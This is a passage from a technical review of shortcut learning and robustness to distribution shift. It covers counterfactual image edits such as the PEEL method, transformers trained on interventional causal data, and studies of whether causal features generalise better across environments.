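Two predictions were less accurate. Editing another shortcut should not have affected groups whose flipped shortcuts had all been edited already, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this to pictures where the network misread the animal but had still answered correctly because of the remaining shortcuts. False accepts also lowered accuracy gradually, not suddenly at a threshold as predicted. With all four shortcuts edited and equal classes, the formula gives a tolerance of 50%, yet a false-accept rate of 30% reduced worst-group accuracy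 by 18.6 points.

In another experiment, the pictures had eight shortcuts and the edits covered four. On pictures where only unedited shortcuts were flipped, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Learning to ignore four shortcuts therefore made the network rely more on the others. Similarly, Joshi and He's models relied too heavily on the core features that crowdworkers had edited.

Alavi also built a version of Waterbirds with a transparent watermark as a second shortcut. The background matched the label 95% of the time, and the watermark matched it 90% of the time. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet.

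| Shortcuts edited | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.5% |
| Watermark | 85.8% |
| Background | 93.4% |
| Both | 98.2% |

Editing the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was flipped. Editing the watermark reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was flipped. These losses were smaller than in the worked example because a pretrained network recognises birds well, so the core is strong.

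Alavi imitated false accepts by replacing some of the birds with birds of the other class and keeping the labels. With only the background edited, a false-accept rate of 5% cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below the 66.5% reached without editing. Worst-group accuracy was even lower, at 47.2%, when training aimed to fit every example.

Before this experiment, Alavi predicted tolerances of 10% with only the background edited and 50% with both shortcuts edited. Both were far too high. The correction for unequal classes gives 3% and 21%, close to where accuracy broke down, but Alavi derived it after seeing the failure, so these results aren't an independent test of it.

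Larger pretrained networks relied less on the two shortcuts but still used them. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy ranged from 54.7% for ResNet-18 to 85.4% for the largest model, a CLIP image network that OpenAI pretrained on captioned pictures. Training with both edits raised worst-group accuracy to between 97% and 99.4% for all six networks.

### Choosing edits and auditing them

These experiments assume that someone already knows which shortcuts to edit. Alavi's method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), tests a list of candidates.

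1. Apply each candidate edit to held-out pictures, and keep the results that the validator accepts.
2. Measure how much each kind of edit changes the network's score for the label, and keep the kinds that change it more than harmless edits do, such as mirroring the picture.
3. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining kind, and drop the kind if its false-accept rate could plausibly exceed 15%.
4. Retrain on edited copies of all the pictures, with a penalty for predicting different labels for a picture and its edited copy.
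5. Repeat until no other candidate has a significant effect.

When shortcuts are redundant, measuring the change in score detects them more reliably than counting changed predictions. A network that uses eight shortcuts will rarely change its prediction when only one of them changes, because the other seven still support the original prediction. In the eight-shortcut experiment, a test based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. PEEL's test, which measures the change in score, found all eight in every run, and worst-group accuracy reached 71.2%.

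In the bird experiment, PEEL selected the background and watermark edits. It also flagged replacing the bird, which naturally changed the network's score, but the audit removed that edit. PEEL reached 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

However, an audit of 50 pictures is too small for the stricter cases. Even if all 50 are correct, the true false-accept rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. This is well below the 21% tolerance when both shortcuts are edited, but above the 3% tolerance when only the background is edited. Showing that the rate is below 3% would take about 100 pictures, all correct. The penalty in step 4 can also make false accepts more harmful, because it pushes the network to give two different birds the same label. With both shortcuts edited and 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

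PEEL also produces an upper bound on the error after an edit:

error on edited data ≤ error on original data + C / (1 − δ)

Here C is the share of accepted edits that change the prediction, and δ is the false-accept rate from the audit. The bound holds because a valid edit keeps the label, so a model that was right about the original can be wrong about the copy only if its prediction changed. Dividing by 1 − δ covers the case where all the changed predictions came from valid edits. Alavi adds allowances for sampling error. The bound was 7.8% to 8.9% on held-out birds, while the measured error was below 2%.

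The bound holds for any model, but it covers only the shortcuts that the edits vary, one edit at a time. It also requires the validator to accept valid edits regardless of what the picture shows. If the validator accepted edits only of pictures that the model already misclassified, the model could be wrong on every accepted edit while the bound stayed low.

### When a generator makes the edits

These benchmarks allow exact edits because their makers assembled the pictures from separate parts. With ordinary photographs, an image generator has to make the changes. Alavi tested both kinds of edit with a version of PEEL that finds candidate shortcuts from the model's mistakes. This version compares pictures the model misclassifies or barely gets right with those the model classifies most confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into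 hypotheses, such as "waterfront scenes", that the edits test. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% |
| Spawrious, one background per class | 55.1% | – | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, several backgrounds per class | 34.1% | – | 46.5% |

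The exact edits give the method a large advantage, because a language model only had to match each hypothesis to an edit from a short list that already contained the right ones. These results therefore show that the method can recognise a known shortcut from mistakes, but not that it can design a suitable edit. Even with this help, exact edits beat last-layer retraining on a group-balanced dataset by only about a point on Waterbirds.

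The statistical test was also more lenient than it looks. It rejected none of the 89 testable hypotheses in the first round of the main runs, and it confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one forest with another. Alavi later added a stricter comparison, which confirmed no placebos and did not change the final choice of edits.

Generated edits improved on ERM on five of the six benchmarks but did much worse than exact edits. Damage to the object was not the main reason in the final setup, where the generator could paint only outside the object, which almost eliminated such damage. A pilot study had used InstructPix2Pix, a text-guided editor, which redrew the bird or car in at least 75% of its edits. Of the edits that passed the validator, 39% to 81% had an altered object. These rates are far above the 9.2% that training could tolerate in the earlier example where only the watermark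 was left unedited.

Many edits also failed to change the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other, although these figures slightly understate the success rate because some edits were meant to change something else. None of the editors tested in the pilot could reliably add or remove the watermark. An unchanged background can't damage the core, but it leaves part of the correlation in place, as when an editor randomises only half of the examples.

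On CelebA, where the label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender, the edits did not help. Two of three runs rejected every proposed edit and kept the original network. The third kept edits to beards and to a stadium background, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%, compared with 43.5% from retraining the last layer on the same pictures without edits. Alavi suggests that editing a beard may disturb the nearby hair, which would change the core feature. Gender and hair are harder to separate in a photograph than an object and its background usually are.

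Alavi also trained a network to generate edits that change the classifier's prediction, and used CLIP to validate them. The network learned to paint over the object, because removing it is the surest way to change a correct prediction. CLIP accepted 79% of the object-altering edits in the cat-and-dog experiment and 92% in the bird experiment. Training on the results gave no reliable improvement. A perfect validator prevented the damage, but the network then found almost no useful edits.

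In text, choosing which kinds of edits to use made little difference. Alavi had a language model rewrite examples from MNLI in 12 ways, including changes to negation, length and word overlap. With ordinary training, BERT's accuracy was 59.0% on HANS, a test of whether models mistake shared words for entailment. Training on all 12 kinds of rewrite raised it to 64.7%, while training on kinds selected based on the model's mistakes raised it to 62.8%. A method that started with a description of the word-overlap shortcut reached 69.8%.

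### Other ways to generate image edits

The generator can learn the confounding that its edits should remove. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* that counterfactual pictures become harder to generate as confounding increases. For example, if most women in the training pictures are blond, a generator used to change someone's gender may also change their hair color.

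They measure confounding between two attributes of a picture by comparing what we learn about one from observing the other with what we would learn from setting the other by intervention. In their causal graph, the attributes affect the picture but not each other, so we learn nothing about one by setting the other, and the measure equals twice the mutual information between them. For two balanced yes-or-no attributes, it is 1.43 bits if they match 95% of the time, 0.38 bits if they match 75% of the time and zero if they are independent.

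Reddy and colleagues start from CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two sets of pictures without matched pairs. They add training terms that separate the attribute being changed from those that should stay the same. The method can address a confounder that nobody recorded, but it can only handle attributes that have labels.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, represent a picture with a pretrained image model and divide this representation into thousands of directions, each meant to capture one visual property. Moving the representation along one direction and decoding the result gives an edited picture. They don't need to train a new generator for each classifier. The method is also fast because it involves no step-by-step optimisation, and they report speeds up to 2,000 times those of the best earlier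 methods.

The method ranks directions by how many edits change the classifier's prediction. It counts an edit only if the decoded picture shows the intended change, which addresses the failure that limited Alavi's generated edits. A teacher, such as a person who compares the pictures before and after the edit, then decides once for each direction whether it represents a shortcut or the object itself.

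In one example, a classifier distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars. The top-ranked direction was automatically named "bin", but the edited pictures showed that it changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. The next direction corresponded to a view down a receding railway track, which is a shortcut. One round of retraining on edits of the track raised average accuracy across the groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, reducing the average error by about a fifth.

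A person has to review the edits because, in this example, an automatic rule that removed whatever changed predictions most would have removed the core feature first. But the gain comes from a single classifier that was already accurate. Judging a whole direction at once saves work, but if the reviewer wrongly accepts a direction, every edit along it becomes a false accept. Ranking by changed predictions may also miss redundant shortcuts, as it did in the eight-shortcut experiment.

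Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, edit pictures without trying to identify a shortcut. They look for the regions whose removal pushes the model towards a particular wrong class, such as "coot" for a picture of a goose. They blur those regions or fill them with average colours, keep the label and train on the result. A model that recognises a swan only by its head then has to learn from the neck and wings too.

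The edits can hide shortcuts that nobody has noticed, because the model's behaviour determines what to mask. This also makes false accepts a serious risk, since the most influential region may contain the only evidence for the label. A filter therefore rejects masks that remove too much of the original meaning.

Chen and colleagues report that their method improved a CLIP model's results by 5.70% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects. These gains don't show whether the model stopped using a particular shortcut. Drawings differ from photographs in texture, background and much else, so a model that learned to recognise more parts of each object could classify drawings better while still relying on the background.

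## Training sequence models on interventional data

An edited picture is a guess at how a scene would have looked with a different background. Interventional data avoid this guesswork because someone makes the change in the real world and records the result.

In the dose example, doctors gave sicker patients more of the drug, and the fitted slope was −0.5 although the true effect was 1. If the hospital instead drew every dose at random, severity would not influence the dose, so their covariance would be zero, the omitted-variable bias would disappear, and regression would give the correct slope of 1. This works even if nobody records severity or suspects that it matters, because a random draw is independent of everything that came before it.

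### Mixing randomised records with ordinary ones

Randomised records are expensive, so the practical question is usually what a few of them can do in a large set of ordinary records. Let α be the share of randomised records, and suppose the random doses vary as much as the doctors' doses did, with variance 2. The covariance of dose and recovery is −1 in the ordinary records and 2 in the randomised ones. A single line through all of them has

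slope = [(1 − α)·(−1) + α·2] / 2 = −0.5 + 1.5α

When 20% of the records are randomised, the slope is −0.2, so the fit still implies that the drug harms patients. The slope rises to zero when a third of the records are randomised, and to 1 only when all of them are.

The extra records reduce the error somewhat. If someone later set all doses at random, a slope of −0.2 would give an average squared error of 11.88, compared with 13.5 for a slope of −0.5 and 9 for a slope of 1. Spreading the random doses more widely also helps, because extreme doses have more influence on the fit. If the random doses had four times the variance, a 20% share of them would give a slope of 0.25.

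A much better remedy is to add a column that marks which doses were random. In a set of 10,000 records, 2,000 randomised ones are enough to estimate the effect as 1 with a standard error of about 0.05. A model that receives this column as an input can also keep both slopes. It needs both because the slope of −0.5 predicts best when a doctor chose the dose in the usual way, and the slope of 1 predicts best when the dose was set from outside. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about models that predict sequences. It treats a value x and its intervened version do(x) as different symbols, so three yes-or-no variables have 64 possible histories instead of 8.

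### Whether a transformer uses the interventional records

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are the best-known kind. They take in information during training, which changes their weights. After training, they can also use information from records in their input (the context), while the weights stay fixed.

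In *Evidence-Type Competition* (July 2026), Xun trained transformers on records from simulated worlds, each a structural causal model with 5 to 12 variables. In the test worlds, raising X raises Y, but a hidden confounder that pushes X up and Y down makes the two negatively correlated. In one sampled world, the correlation was −0.86.

Each example has a few records from one world and a question, such as what Y would be if someone set X to 0.5. The text of each record shows whether it is observational or interventional. For each world, Xun fitted a line to the model's predictions of Y at five values of X. Xun scored the model as right if the slope was above 0.05, reversed if it was below −0.05, and flat in between.

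Xun first gave a 25.7-million-parameter model only observational records in its context and varied the share of training examples that came from interventions.

| Interventional share of training examples | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test worlds with the right sign | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The scores show no upward trend. They are all whole tenths, which suggests only ten test worlds per setting. The average size of the slope grew from 0.169 to 0.384 as the share rose, but the slope stayed negative. The models had learned to predict sizeable effects from interventions but still took the direction from the correlation in the context.

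A few observational records cannot reveal the effect of X when there may be a hidden confounder, so the model could only follow whatever rule had worked best in training. Most training questions concerned pairs of variables without a hidden confounder, where the correlation has the same sign as the effect, so copying the correlation worked well on average. ERM comes to favour other shortcuts in the same way. Leaving out the records stopped the reversals but left the slope close to zero, because the model then had no information about which world it was in.

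### Comparing the evidence in the context

For the main comparison, Xun trained three models only on interventional questions but gave each a different kind of context. The mixed context had four observational records and two interventional records that set X. Xun tested all three models on the same 50 worlds.

| Records in the context | Right | Flat | Reversed | Average slope as a share of the true slope |
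|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.29 |
| Mixed | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.09 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 | 0.42 |

The four reversals in the last row are about as many as chance would produce. Each interventional record is a single noisy draw, and Xun calculated that even a perfect line-fitter given four such records would get the sign wrong in 26% of worlds. Averaging the predictions over eight fresh sets of records, as in the table, lowers this to 9%.

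The models in the three rows differ in both training data and test input, so the table can't show which caused the difference in results. Xun therefore erased the observational records from the input of the model trained on mixed contexts, without retraining it. The model then got seven of nine worlds right, and its average slope rose from −0.09 to 0.56 of the true value. This was about as good as the model trained on interventional records alone, so the mixed model had learned to use interventional evidence, and the observational records were interfering. Nine worlds is a small sample, but a larger test supports the same conclusion. It varied the number of observational records alongside four interventional ones, and 37 worlds had valid answers throughout.

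| Observational records in the context | Right | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 17 | 9 | 11 |

The pattern closely resembles the pooled regression. Four observational records and two randomised ones correspond to α = 1/3, where the pooled slope in the dose example is exactly zero. The mixed model's average slope was also close to zero. A network would behave roughly this way if it averaged over all its records and ignored the type written on each one.

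Doubling the number of interventional records in the mixed context should have helped a network that pools, but Xun reports exactly the same counts in the 50 worlds and the same average slope to three decimals. Such a match would be odd if the model were reading the two extra records, so the result needs checking.

The content of the observational records also mattered. When Xun replaced all their values with zeros, the model got 25 of 33 worlds right, compared with 16 with the real records. It got 21 right with records from a different world and 20 with shuffled values. So realistic numbers of any kind lowered the model's accuracy somewhat, and the misleading correlation probably lowered it further, though the evidence for that further drop is weak (p was about 0.07 to 0.08).

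### A shortcut in the interventional data

The effect is positive in all 50 test worlds and in every training world. A model that predicted a positive effect regardless of context would have scored 50 out of 50, nine more than the best model in the table.

Xun found this bias by testing the models on 50 confounded worlds from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions. The effect was negative in 27 of these worlds. The model trained only on interventional records reversed the sign in 24 of the 27, and the mixed model in 25. The model with observational contexts did not have this bias. Randomising X had removed the confounding within each world, but not a regularity that held across all the worlds, which the two biased models used as a shortcut.

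Xun then retrained the models with the signs of both the effect and the confounding flipped at random from world to world. The correlation was still misleading, but always guessing "positive" no longer worked. On worlds like those in training, the model with interventional contexts reached an average slope of 0.74 of the true value, compared with 0.18 for its predecessor. The mixed model's slope was −0.06. This is better evidence than the 50-world table that a transformer can learn to infer the direction of an effect from interventional records, because always guessing "positive" can't explain the result.

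On CLadder, however, predicted effects were still too high by about 0.21 after retraining, compared with 0.23 before. The retraining had removed the shortcut only within the training distribution. Xun doesn't know why the models default to positive answers on inputs unlike their training data.

Xun also repeated the main comparison with models of 0.93 billion parameters. The mixed model reversed 14 of the 44 worlds in which it gave valid answers (32%), and the interventional-only model reversed 3 of 50 (6%). The gap remained, but the larger interventional-only model got only 14 worlds right and was flat in 33. It had trained for the same number of steps as the small one but with a lower learning rate, so it may have needed more training. These results are therefore not evidence about scale in either direction.

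The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and all its training worlds come from one family of simulations. Its questions are all about what Y would be if someone set X, so they test robustness to only one kind of distribution shift, and that shift is stated in the question. The study does not test whether a classifier trained partly on interventional records would keep its accuracy at a new hospital.

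### Training on many simulated causal models

Xun's first experiment required predicting effects from observational records alone. Other researchers have done much the same with more success. In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to read a whole table of observational data and predict the outcome of an intervention.

1. Draw a structural causal model at random.
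2. Generate a table of observational records from it.
3. Set the treatment from outside in the same causal model and record the outcomes.
4. Show the network the observational table, ask it to predict those outcomes and adjust the weights.

After millions of training rounds, the network can estimate effects from a new table immediately, without a causal graph from the user. The interventional data appear only as training targets, never in the context.

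As a control, Robertson and colleagues trained a second network, Dont-PFN, on the same simulations but had it predict observational outcomes instead of interventional ones. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better, which shows that the choice of training target matters. Do-PFN also beat common methods for estimating effects across six kinds of causal graph.

Training can't remove the ambiguity in observational data, however, and Robertson and colleagues prove only that their procedure gives the best approximation on average over the simulations. Suppose the simulations contained just the two dose models that fit the same records, with an effect of 1 if there is a hidden confounder and −0.5 if there isn't. The best answer then depends on how common each was in training. If nine in ten simulations had no confounder, the average predicted effect would be

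0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.35

and this would be the answer for ten patients or ten million. What a well-trained network can do is report its uncertainty, here a 10% chance that the effect is really 1.

Do-PFN seems to do this. Its simulations include hidden confounders, and in the test case with an unrecorded one, it predicted better than the alternatives, and its predictions were spread widely, by about the right amount. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the data can contain traces of the causal structure, as in the version of the dose example with coin tosses, where the shape of the data ruled out one of the two equations. Still, every method they tested did worse when variables were missing. They also acknowledge that Do-PFN depends on how well its simulations match reality, and most of their tests used simulations too. For the two real datasets, they computed the "correct" effects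 from an accepted causal graph and had no experiment to check them against.

*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design but is trained only on simulations that satisfy ignorability. This condition excludes hidden confounding by requiring that, once the recorded variables are held fixed, the choice of treatment is unrelated to what the outcome would be under each treatment. The dose example violates ignorability if severity is missing from the records, and a method that assumes ignorability provides no reason to doubt the slope of −0.5.

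*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark that compares models of this kind on equal terms. It uses generated worlds in which a confounder affects both treatment and outcome, and varies which variable the models receive alongside the basic data. One version provides the confounder itself. Others provide proxies for it, a step through which the treatment acts, or a random influence on the treatment that affects the outcome only through the treatment. Each version contains enough information to calculate the effect, given the right assumptions, and the correct answer is the same in every version.

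The models' rankings varied substantially between versions, and none did best across all of them. A simpler approach used an ordinary predictive network to estimate the quantities in a known causal formula, with a different formula for each version. It was competitive with the specialised models and beat several of them.

Jung and colleagues also changed part of the causal mechanism without changing the effect. The estimates should have stayed the same, but they changed by different amounts for different models. Of the tests in this group, this one comes closest to measuring robustness to a new environment. The others measure how accurately a model answers causal questions, and as the dose example showed, a model that estimates the causal effect correctly doesn't always predict better.

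### Teaching causal rules as text

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) taught the rules directly instead of using numerical records. A typical training example contains the premises that X1 causes X2 and X2 causes X3, the question of whether X1 causes X3, and the answer "Yes". They generated about 175,000 examples and trained a transformer with 67 million parameters from scratch.

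The training graphs were chains of three to six variables, and the test graphs were longer or had branches. On a hard test with nine variables, a small model trained only on forward-pointing chains was 61% accurate. Adding variety by reversing some arrows in the training chains raised this to 76%. GPT-4 reached 90% without special training. On branching graphs with 12 variables, the small model was around 70% accurate, where guessing gives 50%.

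Vashishtha and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, on examples of the rule for deciding from a graph which variables are independent once others are held fixed. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about this rule, from a separate benchmark, rose from 33% to 50%. On yes-or-no questions, its accuracy rose to 70% from a starting point reported as 60% in the results table but 30% in the introduction. Fine-tuning the model on chains of causes instead raised its F1 score for inferring causes from statements about correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

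These results are only about answering causal questions. The study assumes no unobserved confounders, and its yes-or-no questions about causes include the graph. A model could learn the rules perfectly and still rely on a metal marker when reading scans, because nothing in the training connects the two tasks.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

A model that needs interventional evidence about the case at hand could collect that evidence itself. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model can learn to experiment just by imitating recordings of someone else's experiments.

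In the simplest task, five variables are connected by a causal graph that changes in every episode. A simulated expert first sets each variable in turn to see what happens, then makes the intervention that most increases a given target. A transformer learned to copy the expert's actions. In the training graphs, variable D never influenced variable E, directly or indirectly, although the two could be correlated through other variables. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E. The model experimented, found the new connection and came close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more often than choices based on correlations did. It failed when it could only observe the variables at test time.

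The training was passive, but the recordings weren't observational, because they showed interventions and their results. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to reading a scientific paper, whose data are still experimental even though the reader wasn't in the laboratory. At test time, the model had a new intervention on every variable, much like Xun's most successful model, whose context contained only interventions.

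Another of their experiments concerns shortcuts. Agents had to pick the right object in a simple visual game. In training, the right object always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents couldn't tell from the data which of the three mattered. Some agents also learned to predict a short explanation that mentioned only one feature, such as the object's unique shape. In a test where the odd shape, colour and texture were on different objects, these agents consistently chose the object that stood out in the feature their explanations had mentioned.

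This is a test of robustness because the correlation from training was gone. A few words per example did what no amount of reweighting could have done with perfectly confounded data. But whoever wrote the explanations had to know which feature was the core one, since the agents would have learned the wrong rule just as reliably from an explanation that named the wrong feature. Swapping pizza for sushi in a review takes the same kind of knowledge.

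Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Its prompt contained four worked examples of experiments in a text version of the game, and only two of the three features mattered in those examples. Chinchilla could then solve new cases where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Chinchilla had learned only to predict text, so at least some of the skill came from passive training. Lampinen and colleagues caution that confounding remains a problem for passive learners, and that their causal graphs were small and simple.

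Their expert tried every variable, or every relevant one, which becomes impractical in larger systems. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a language model to choose which variable to set next by comparing how much it would learn from each option. With 30 variables, the total prediction error was 1.95, compared with 5.80 for random interventions. Their method requires the causal graph in advance and estimates only the strength and form of its connections, so it wouldn't discover a hidden confounder missing from the graph.

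### When a model's own actions count as evidence

Recordings of experts can also mislead a model that imitates them, even if it predicts the experts perfectly. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in the recordings, the prize is in box 1 whenever the expert opens box 1.

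Now a model that has learned these recordings has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks one at random, since the expert chose each box half the time. Having picked box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because in its data that choice always came from someone who knew. The location of the prize is a hidden confounder of action and outcome, and the two probabilities are

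P(prize | box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 0.5

The first is correct when the expert chooses, and the second when the model does. Here the model's own output misleads it, whereas in the example of a car that brakes when its dashboard light is on, the model relies on a misleading input. More recordings of the expert would only reinforce the error.

The effect builds up over repeated choices. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. If machine 3 is the best, the expert is six times as likely to choose it as if it is not, and a loss on it is a third as likely. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's therefore doubles the odds of machine 3 being the best relative to each other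 machine, which raises its probability from 20% to 33%. If the model treats the choice as an intervention and learns only from the loss, the probability falls to about 8%.

Ortega and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of both. In one run of the first kind, the model played a bad machine 19 times and won five times. In all three runs of the second kind, it had mostly settled on the best machine by the end.

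The proposed solution requires an expert during training. After the model acts, the expert, who knows the hidden variable, shows what they would have done at that point. The model learns to predict the expert's action, while its own action is recorded as an intervention. In general, this is impossible with old recordings alone. Once the model chooses differently from the expert, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the model's choice may come from an expert who faced a different situation.

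Lampinen and colleagues' agents succeeded with only recordings, which seems to contradict this result, but their expert had no private information. It started out ignorant and had to experiment, so the recording contained everything that guided its decisions. Given that recording, its actions gave no further information about the hidden causal graph, and observing an action was equivalent to intervening. The expert with the boxes, by contrast, had private information. People collecting demonstrations can often influence whether demonstrators have unrecorded information, by limiting what they know or by recording it.

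Ortega and colleagues make a mathematical argument supported by small simulations, with no trained language model, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. They expect it to be minor when the context already reveals the hidden variable. For a language model, the words it produces are actions and the user's words are observations. If the model wrongly infers what a user wants and then treats its own reply as evidence, it assigns that inference a higher probability. Similarly, training later models on text from earlier ones, without labeling its source, can reinforce the earlier models' errors on a larger scale.

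## What happens under natural shifts

Most of the large gains so far were on shifts that researchers built, for instance by adding a suffix to reviews or pasting birds onto the wrong background. A move to another hospital, state or year changes many things at once, and nobody knows beforehand which correlations will stop holding.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares the new method with an ERM baseline that has the same data, kind of model and amount of tuning. An outdated baseline can make a useless method look good, as the Waterbirds results showed. Researchers must also choose the settings without looking at the test environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that information about the test data can leak in through model selection or a pretrained network, and recommends testing on several new environments instead of one.

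The shift also has to change the correlation that the method is meant to remove. If cows in the new photographs stand on grass as often as before, a model gains nothing by ignoring the grass. Results for each group are necessary because an average can hide a failure in a small group. Accuracy on the original distribution matters too, since a method that loses ten points there to gain two on the shifted data is seldom worth using.

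### Causal features in sixteen prediction tasks

If the relation between a label and its causes is stable, a model restricted to those causes should transfer better than one that uses all available features. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks, including predicting income, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. The data were tables of survey, school and hospital records, each with a natural division into environments.

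They sorted the features of each table using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. The arguably causal set also included features that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal, including education, former smoking and sex. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. Six others, such as high blood pressure, were anti-causal, meaning diabetes affects them.

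Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model on each set of features. They gave every method 50 tuning trials and picked the settings by accuracy in the training environment. The main comparison used about 42,000 models.

In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy, up to the margin of error, in both the original and the new environment. Models using the arguably causal features did at least as well as those using the strictly causal ones in every task. Causal models also did not lose less accuracy in the new environment, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more than models using all the features. The one apparent exception was hospital mortality, where the causal model avoided a loss by predicting the majority label.

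Models using only the causal features essentially predicted the majority label in seven of the 16 tasks, so part of the result reflects how little those features predicted. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt classed only five of 7,491 features as causal. The arguably causal set is a better test of the theory, and its result is less dramatic. In 15 of the tasks, the accuracy lost by models using that set was indistinguishable from the accuracy lost by models using all the features.

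Anti-causal features alone predicted about as well as a constant guess in the original environment, and in two of five tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

None of the five causal training methods tested, including IRM, improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks that had enough training environments to run them. Algorithms that try to find causes from the data alone usually found none. One identified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although the causation runs the other way.

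### Objections to the result

Nastl and Hardt accept that they probably sorted some features wrongly. They checked how much this matters by removing causal features one at a time, adding single features to the arguably causal set, and drawing 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets significantly beat the full table in the new environment. For a table with seven features, 500 draws can cover nearly all of the 127 possible sets, but a table with 25 features has over 33 million. The check is therefore good evidence that a few sorting errors would not change the result, but weaker evidence that no set of features beats the full table.

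The exceptions came from a task that involved predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Models did better in the new environment when they weren't told which skill the question tested, such as rounding. This doesn't support the case for causal features, because the skill plainly affects whether the answer is right.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features classed as causal had the largest shifts in their relation to the label, while many non-causal ones hardly shifted. In the income task, the shifting features included place of birth and race. They conclude that either features had been misclassified or unrecorded confounders were present, and that the models using all features did better because they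 could use stable non-causal ones.

Another possible explanation is that the label's relation with a single cause shifted while its relation with all its causes together stayed the same. The theory only requires the relation with all the causes together to be stable. Suppose the risk of an accident is 10% on an ordinary morning, ice adds 20 points and darkness adds 10. If half of the icy mornings are dark, the risk on icy mornings is 35%; if all of them are, it is 40%. Ice and darkness have the same effects in both cases. Judging features one at a time can't distinguish this kind of shift from a hidden confounder or a mistake in sorting.

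Machlanski and colleagues also ask how strong a shift must be before causal features pay off. In their simulation,

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s sets the strength and direction of their link to y. (The equation generates y from r, so "non-causal" here really means "liable to change".) In training, s is 1. The model with all features wins if s stays at 1 in the test data, and the model with only x wins if s becomes −1. The crossover is easy to work out if the features are independent with mean zero. The full model's extra error is proportional to (1 − s)² and the causal model's to s², so the causal model wins only when s falls below one half. The unstable features have to lose more than half of their link to the label before ignoring them is worthwhile.

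Nastl and Hardt agree with much of this. They say their findings contradict the idea that ordinary tables meet the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself, and that it is up to supporters of causal methods to provide real datasets where these methods do better. The objections are more convincing as a defense of the theory than of its use in practice. If half the causes of income are missing from a table, knowing which of the remaining features are causes won't produce a stable predictor.

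Nastl and Hardt also suggest why using every available feature works. They observe that if environments differ only in how common each kind of example is, the best classifier in one is the best in all, so it makes sense to approximate it using all the features. This is true if the change in frequency depends only on the recorded features. It fails in the X-ray example, where the two hospitals have the same four kinds of scan in proportions that depend on illness as well as on the marker. The best guess is "ill" for every scan in hospital A and "healthy" for every scan in hospital B.

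### When the hidden confounder shifts

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounders explain why ERM with all the features does so well. A shift in the confounder changes P(Y | X), so invariant features alone are not enough to predict well, and features that carry information about the confounder help even if they don't cause the label.

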